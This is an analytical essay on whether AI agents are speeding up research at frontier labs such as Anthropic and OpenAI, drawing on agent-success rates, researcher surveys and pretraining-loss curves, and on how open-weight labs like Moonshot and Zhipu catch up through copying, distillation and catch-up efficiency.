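A fair comparison would need the same index, over the same period, for a laboratory behind the frontier. It would have to include that laboratory's unreleased models, because Anthropic's estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest internal ones, and separate the effect of AI from that of chips at both companies. No laboratory behind the frontier has given outsiders that kind of access.

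AI may speed up Anthropic's research more than its followers' because Anthropic's researchers work with models that nobody else can use and have more computation to test what those models suggest. It may instead help followers more, because they can learn from methods that Anthropic has already shown to work, unless those methods are kept secret. McCandlish's reason for the redactions makes sense only if followers can learn this way, since there would be no point in hiding a roadmap that other laboratories couldn't follow.

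## OpenAI: who uses the agents, and what the training record shows

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers the whole company, so it doesn't show which researchers gained most from AI. OpenAI has published more about its own staff in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November). Both rely heavily on records of how people in OpenAI's research organisation use coding agents, including its own Codex. OpenAI chose what to measure and what to publish, and it called the September measurements preliminary.

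### What the agents finish without help

Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would have taken four to eight hours. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an unclear outcome.

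Doubling an agent's success rate can save much more than twice as much time, because somebody has to instruct the agent and check its work even when it fails. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, delegating it takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. With a 23% success rate, the task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.81 hours on average, which saves 11 minutes. With a 46% success rate, it takes 2.12 hours and saves 53 minutes. If the success rate is below about 17%, delegating takes longer on average than doing the task by hand.

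Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the software that runs finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language article on the November report, also gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. In the example above, an agent saves almost two hours per task if it succeeds 79% of the time, and 15 minutes if it succeeds 25% of the time.

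The 72% mostly reflects the diffusion of existing knowledge, since somebody at the company usually knows the answer already. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined. Agents therefore seem to spread knowledge even within a frontier lab.

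The same is true outside research. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of non-developers at the company who use Codex has risen twelvefold since August 2025. Some of them now automate tasks and fix code, work that other people used to do.

The rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes. If half of all tasks were monitoring and half were writing software to run models, the average success rate would be 52%. If only a fifth were monitoring, it would be 36%, with no difference in the agents' ability. But the September report also found that researchers were delegating longer and more ambitious tasks, which could hide some of the improvement. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed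 at least one human intervention.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters expect too much. Forecasters often extrapolate from benchmarks to estimate how long a task AI can complete at a given reliability. Naam finds that at 80% reliability, this length grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a description of daily research. It is weaker evidence that AI adds little to research, because in the example above an agent starts to save time at a success rate far below 80%.

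### Heavy users and what their spending buys

In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Both figures are based on list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay.

The heaviest users are clearly pulling further ahead in dollars, as OpenAI says, but the trend relative to the median is less clear. In mid-August the figures were just over $600 for the median researcher and $7,000 for the heaviest users, a ratio of about 12. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives $1,500 and $11,000 for September, a ratio of about 7. By October the ratio was back to about 10. The typical researcher's use has therefore grown about as fast as the heaviest users' since the summer.

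None of this shows who benefits most. The spending totals include failed attempts and work that nobody used. Some researchers' work suits agents better, and a person who lets sixteen agents try the same idea will spend more than someone who gets it right with one. We also can't tell from spending whether the heavy users are the best researchers or people who need more help.

A test by METR suggests that spending ten times as much on agents may bring far less than ten times the benefit. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people put in about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed. It then let six AI models work on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while $10,000 of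 human labour would have bought about 4%. Agents were better value than people only for small budgets, up to $3,300 at best. METR considers the estimate for human labour very uncertain, and OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

Running time doesn't measure scientific output either. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown a 3.1-fold increase in scientific output. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number per person reached a record in August. OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

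A survey of 101 research staff gives a closer measure of the agents' value. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computation. Under Greenblatt's rule for labour and computation, a team that loses 40% of its people works at 0.6^0.55, or 76%, of its former speed. If agents make up for exactly that loss, they speed up research by a factor of 1.3. Applying the same rule to the answer about computation gives a factor of about 1.2.

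Both figures are far below the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls. They rest on a rough rule and hypothetical questions, but a question about giving up colleagues or chips probably makes people think harder than one about how productive they feel. Another poll suggests a higher value: Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

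### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the key ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every key idea they named, though models helped carry out those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with important insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training (reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining) credited people with all the ideas they named.

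This is limited evidence that AI has begun to contribute to discovery at the frontier. People may underrate help that came in many small suggestions, or overrate a suggestion they would soon have thought of themselves. The agents' token use is consistent with the interviews, since high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote for researchers as of August.

Researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, and that some of their output needs close checking before anyone runs it at scale. But one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer.

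### Has OpenAI sped up?

If agents had greatly sped up OpenAI's research, its models should be improving faster. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's own estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, a much smaller increase than the doubling METR estimated for Anthropic. The 17% is uncertain because the two trends cover different periods and may use different benchmarks, and Epoch AI's estimate includes other companies' models.

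In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger adds support for the idea that Anthropic's acceleration was a delayed benefit from reasoning models. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, so coding agents would explain little of the acceleration. Epoch AI's finding of no acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark fits this account. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning.

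The argument seriously challenges METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, but it is less informative about agents' effect now. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked, so most of the period since August 2025 came before heavy use began. Research also takes months to reach a finished model, so any effect of the agents researchers used in October might not appear in the index until 2027.

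### What pretraining loss measures

In November, OpenAI published a second kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. The company measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training.

Suppose two models each predict four fragments of a program. The table shows the probability p each model gives to the correct fragment, and the resulting loss, −ln p.

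| Correct next fragment | Model A: probability | Model A: loss | Model B: probability | Model B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | 99% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Name of a variable used earlier | 60% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.22 |
| Name of the right function | 20% | 1.61 | 40% | 0.92 |
| Word in a programmer's comment | 15% | 1.90 | 15% | 1.90 |
| Average | | 1.01 | | 0.76 |

Both models predict the bracket well because it follows from the rules of the language. Model B is better at predicting the two names, which requires working out what the program is doing. This is the main reason to expect a lower loss to bring other abilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Model A's perplexity is 2.7 and Model B's is 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options.

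### OpenAI's record

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its models for more than a year. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct fragment rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Nobody could have predicted from these numbers alone which abilities would appear. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

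In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Up to February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki describes, compared with about three years at the old rate.

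An acceleration is surprising because each doubling of computation in pretraining usually lowers the loss by less than the last one did. A company that scaled up steadily should therefore see its curve flatten.

The factor of seven is partly due to slow progress beforehand. According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The old rate of 0.022 therefore averages one early drop and a long plateau. The early drop was 0.08, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most about a year apart. Since February, the loss has fallen at most about twice as fast as it did then.

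### What caused the drop in 2026

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. That agrees with the interviews, in which Codex first appears as a source of pretraining ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more detailed account of the same kind and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements it had saved up, and then used chips that it had not been able to put to full use. gw argues that the five or six months between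 Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were long enough for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four.

gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but it is the simplest explanation and it matches the timing. It also leads to a different forecast. Saved-up improvements run out, so the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used them. Pachocki instead thinks that AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. He concedes that the field depends more on experiments, though he also says that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate well into 2027, gw's explanation will become much harder to defend.

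### How far to trust the curve

A tokenizer divides text into the fragments that a model predicts. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes that the published losses may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 950 fragments instead of 1,000, a model with the same total loss will have a loss per fragment of about 0.95 instead of 0.90. The change could therefore have hidden some real progress during the plateau after GPT-4, which would make the old rate too low and the factor of seven too high. The tokenizer change would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

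The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, particularly because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. A small sample makes each loss less certain, but it affects comparisons between models less because every model predicted the same code. A more serious problem may be that OpenAI's researchers chose among designs partly by how well they did on this dataset, which over several years could favour designs that suit these particular files.

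The dataset also covers only one kind of text. A company that adds more code to its training data, or code that looks more like its own, will get a lower loss on this test even if its models improve less at everything else. In one outside comparison, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same dataset with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Few other companies could repeat the test, because they use different tokenizers and don't have OpenAI's code.

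Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would miss much of the progress in AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and describes the drawbacks of pretraining loss as a measure. Its main examples compare the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to IT之家's Chinese-language article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

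| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below o1 and o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

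### Was data the limit?

OpenAI's loss hardly moved for almost three years up to the end of 2025, despite large investments, and then dropped in 2026. The drop shows that any limit set by a shortage of useful text was not fixed, though someone with access to the curve at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the company was running out. If gw is right, the plateau had more to do with problems in training large models than with data.

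OpenAI's explanation doesn't establish how much of the drop came from data, since "long-term research" may include work on data. Larger training runs also usually need more data, unless the company repeats what it has. So OpenAI either found more useful data in 2026 or made better use of its old supply, and the loss curve doesn't show which.

The models from the plateau also show that a laboratory can advance without better text prediction. Most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, and a shortage of environments for it would not appear in the loss curve. Agents could help build these environments, but their 29% success rate makes them much less useful for this than for monitoring training runs. For now, AI seems to do less to expand this part of the data supply than to speed up the research that uses it.

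An episode in August suggests that computation was scarcer than things to try, at least in reinforcement learning. After evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. The following week, the computation they used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but that same week they filled about 85% of the freed chips with work on other models. This would have been harder if the company had run out of useful environments. The episode was brief, though, and the work that filled the chips may not have been valuable.

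A future plateau in the loss would also be hard to interpret. In the example of the four fragments, a model that predicted the first three perfectly would still have an average loss of 0.47 if nobody could do better than 15% on the word in the comment. Real code has a similar floor because programmers make arbitrary choices, and OpenAI does not know how high it is. If the floor is at 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the loss that a model could remove. If it is at 0.6, the same fall removed almost half. Near the floor, the curve will flatten even if the models keep improving and the company has plenty of data. OpenAI expects each small reduction there to bring a larger gain in ability.

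## The labs behind the frontier

METR's doubling at Anthropic is hard to interpret without knowing what happened at the labs trailing Anthropic. Labs that publish open-weight models are the easiest to measure, because anyone can download and test their models. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), which makes GLM.

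### How far behind they are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to the first public closed model that reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

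Such figures depend on the day they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The gap in points also varies. On the better-known Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best open model was 9 points behind in mid-June, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?* A Mozilla report put the gap at 3 points at the start of September (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). By early December it was 11 to 12, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index during this time, so the three figures are only roughly comparable.

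The lag is longer in some skills. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the top open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, but closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. In July, scaling01 noted that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on a benchmark of difficult mathematics.

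Training for the test probably explains some of this variation. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. A follower can build training tasks that resemble public questions, but not ones it has never seen. Interconnects expects open models to stay close especially in coding, because any lab can train on the public code online and have a computer score the attempts.

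### Does each generation catch up in half the time?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, give the strongest evidence that followers are getting faster. Writing for the research company SemiAnalysis, they divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they chose benchmarks typical of the time and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which opened the reasoning era in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the agent era. Catching up took about twice as long in the early-scaling era as in the reasoning era, so the time has roughly halved with each era.

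That trend rests on three points, and the last depends on which model counts as first. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. Measured against GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by 29% instead of nearly half. The first serious open challenger also started closer, at 12.1 points behind in the reasoning era compared with 35.8 in the early-scaling era, so a shorter catch-up time doesn't prove that followers improved faster.

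The leaders also released models more often. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with 120 days between frontier releases in the reasoning era. At those rates, leaders released about 2.2 models while followers were matching o1-preview and about 2.9 while they were matching Opus 4.5. By this count followers did not get closer to the leaders, though releases vary in how much progress they represent.

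Benchmarks may also make the labs behind the frontier look stronger than they are. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, but Cloutier and colleagues say their company still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

### Why a lag in months can mislead

When the frontier moves faster, a lag of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimates that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 5.7 months, and that open models were 5.7 months behind. Open models could therefore complete tasks half as long as the best models could. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, they would manage tasks only a quarter as long.

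In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), open models' lag may also have shrunk while the gap in ability grew slightly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025, so the midpoint fell by almost a third, from 8 months to 5.5. But AISI had also cut its estimate of the frontier's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). With the older figures, closed models could handle tasks 2^(8/8), or 2, times as long as open models could. With the newer figures, the ratio is 2^(5.5/4.7), or 2.25.

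This comparison is not conclusive, because the 4.7-month figure covers the whole period since late 2024. If the frontier was already moving that fast in 2025, the old ratio was about 3.3 and followers did gain ground. However, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat even the faster trend. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi describes the lag as fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

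These lags are all backward-looking. The forward-looking gap, the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier, is harder to estimate but more useful for judging how long a lead will last. In July, scaling01 put Moonshot's Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Moonshot's trend suggested that the company would match it around 23 December, a forward-looking gap of 8.6 months.

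Moonshot may have reached Mythos Preview's level early. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used, and Fable 5 is within about a point of scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. That would make the forward-looking gap about seven months, still longer than the backward-looking one. The test is imperfect because scaling01 had found Kimi K3 much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index than on Epoch AI's.

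Forecasts of when open models will overtake closed ones are very sensitive to small differences in speed. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind on the length of software task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would take the lead in about 11 months. But METR puts the frontier's doubling time at about 4.2 months, and with that figure overtaking would take nearly five years. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but anyone's forecast would be just as sensitive to these differences.

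Lags in months are therefore a poor test of whether AI has helped leaders more. Suppose, in the model of the gap, that discovery at the frontier doubled in October 2025 and followers got no help. Fourteen months later, the distance in capability would have more than doubled, but the backward-looking lag would be 6.8 months instead of 6, a difference too small for any of these measurements to detect.

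The gap in index points is a better test, and so far it does not show followers losing ground on that scale. The average gap was 7 points in October 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 8 in the first months of 2026. Under the model, the gap would have grown by about two-thirds over the first five months if only the frontier had sped up. Either followers sped up too, or the frontier as a whole accelerated less than METR found at Anthropic. The averages cover overlapping generations of models and end in May, so they could have missed a later change.

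### Models that outsiders cannot test

A public model reflects how far a laboratory had progressed when it finished the model. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after training ended. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February.

Followers also delay releasing finished models, so only the difference in delays changes the lag. Suppose Anthropic held Fable 5.1 for 114 days after finishing it, and Moonshot held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30 days before releasing its weights. The 64-day lag between releases would then correspond to 64 + 114 − 30, or 148 days between the finished models.

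Cloutier and colleagues argue that longer safety testing by the leaders does not explain the shorter lags of 2026, since GPT-4's delay was longer than Fable's. scaling01 disagrees about the summer of 2026, arguing that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their most capable models while the legal position was uncertain. The Intelligence Index gap grew from 3 points to 11 or 12 after the leaders' autumn releases, which supports scaling01's account, although the index's tests had changed, making the comparison less reliable.

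### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI thinks laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computation could keep up in several ways, but only invention can take them past the frontier. Scarcity gives these laboratories some advantage in inventing, because they have good reason to try risky ideas for saving computation, while a leader may hesitate to risk a training run that costs many times more. Moonshot says two changes to the design of Kimi K3 let it turn extra computation and data into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

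A gain of 2.5 times would still leave a fourfold gap for a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computation, even if the leaders had found nothing in the meantime and never copied Moonshot's gain. The leaders can copy published ideas and test more of their own. They can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living.

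By a rough estimate from Greenblatt's rule, a follower with the same labour as the leader but a tenth of the computation does research at 0.1^0.45, or 35%, of the leader's speed. It would need 6.6 times as much labour to catch up to that speed without more computation. If AI multiplies everyone's labour by the same factor, the 35% doesn't change. Followers therefore gain relative to leaders only if AI helps their researchers more, which seems unlikely while the leaders have better models.

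### Copying methods

A follower can also learn a leader's methods from publications, from gossip among researchers, by hiring people who know them, or by reconstructing them. Knowing that something is possible also helps a great deal. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used to train o1.

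Copying still takes work. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just follow a recipe. Even a laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. AI agents could shorten the experiments and the programming, but they could shorten the training run only if they made it more efficient or the laboratory got more chips.

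Epoch AI doubts that copying gives followers much of an advantage, because leaders also read open papers and hire from smaller laboratories and universities. But copying saves followers some money on research, which they can spend on their own ideas.

### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

Distillation gives followers the clearest advantage, because the leading laboratory has no better model to distil. It also needs little data. Developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from interactions with Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. thezvi believes that Moonshot clearly used distillation from Claude, probably from Fable, to build Kimi K3, but that this is far from the whole explanation and the model's size matters more.

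A distilled model loses more ability the smaller it is. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters, or adjustable numbers, for each token and scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Distilled models can also do much better on the benchmarks their makers had in mind than on other work. Because of such results, Epoch AI doubts that distillation can close the gap.

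Leading labs distil too, but mostly to make cheaper versions of models they already have. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Training on a stronger model's answers can give a follower a good start, but the follower needs more than those answers to surpass that model. Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes environments and computation that the answers don't fully supply.

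### Catch-up efficiency and why it is so high

All three routes contribute to catch-up efficiency, the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing capability. The usual estimate of progress in training methods had been about a factor of three a year, based on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that covered pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025.

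Scher matched Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each of several score levels, he listed the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line to show how fast that minimum fell. The median rate of decline across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was almost 60. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models outscored another from 7.5 months earlier with about a tenth of the computation, which is a decline by a factor of 10^(12/7.5), or about 40, a year.

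The results for single levels ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year, which critics took as a sign that the method is unreliable. One critic argued that the high figures came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Scher removed both models and got factors of 16 and 44, and the critic conceded the point. Other objections are harder to rebut. Newer models may have been trained for the benchmarks, and a count of training computation leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer.

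The two sides' estimates ended up fairly close. Scher's overall estimate was a factor of 20 for the coming year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. The critic's prediction of the cheapest model that would reach a particular score by September 2026 implied a factor of about 13.

These rates imply waiting times. If the computation needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of r each year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's training computation can match it after 12 × log 10 ÷ log r months.

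| Yearly fall in computation needed | Wait for a laboratory with a tenth of the computation |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 12 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 20 times | 9 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The measured lags of three to seven months are at or below the bottom of this table, so a factor of three is almost certainly too low for catching up. The lags don't necessarily mean that the true rate is above 60, because Epoch AI's tenfold gap is in total spending on computation, and followers may be closer to the leaders in the size of their largest training runs. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, comparable to outside guesses for some of the leading closed models.

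None of this measures how fast the frontier advances. If every leading lab stopped work for a year, followers could still learn to match old models with a twentieth of the computation. Catch-up efficiency would then be 20, even though the frontier hadn't moved. A forecast that used Scher's figure for the leaders' own progress would therefore count the spread of existing knowledge as new discovery.

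### Computation, shared progress and company methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what everyone learns from what single companies know. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

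where y is a model's score after a correction for guessing and c is its training computation. The term δ is the progress that all developers shared by the time of release, ν is the lasting advantage of the model's developer, and ε is whatever is peculiar to the model.

Any of these terms can be expressed as an equivalent multiple of computation. Ten times as much computation raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789. Shared progress had raised them by 0.692 by the last part of the period, which is equivalent to multiplying computation by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. By the same calculation, Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient.

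Mertens and colleagues then compared early and late models, once for the best score and once for the smallest model able to score 15%.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
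| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Training computation at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than all of the improvement there. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to computation. Below the frontier, the computation needed for a score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, and shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to that reduction. New levels of performance therefore came from scale, while better methods mostly let followers reach old levels with less computation.

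The study describes an era that has ended, because it leaves out reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which improved greatly on GPT-4o with almost no change in pretraining loss. METR also found that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. The computation figures for large closed models, including GPT-4.5, are estimates by outsiders, but computation remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues excluded those models.

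Company methods may also be less of a secret recipe than the title suggests. They include good datasets and access to strong teacher models, which rivals can sometimes get too. Even after adjusting for release date, a single developer's models varied in efficiency by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The developer therefore seems unable to repeat its best result reliably, so it may not have a complete recipe for others to copy.

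### What still holds followers back

Followers can learn new methods quickly and still lack the computing power to use them. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chinese chipmakers are behind. For these reasons, Epoch AI thought in April that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that it may be widening. The effect of the controls depends partly on whether Chinese laboratories can smuggle chips or rent them through cloud companies.

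Chip controls can't fully explain why labs fall behind, because they don't apply to Amazon, whose open model was almost three months further behind than Moonshot's.

A laboratory needs chips to run even a free model. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.5 terabytes, and one widely used program for running such models requires at least eight Nvidia GB300 processors. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index. A small laboratory may therefore be able to download a strong AI researcher but not run many copies of it.

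Secrecy slows copying, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting parts of METR's report. Cloutier and colleagues think rivals always work out the key advances eventually, so secrecy only delays them. Restricting access to a model also blocks distillation from it, and Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long that delays rivals. In April, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations that defend software against attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

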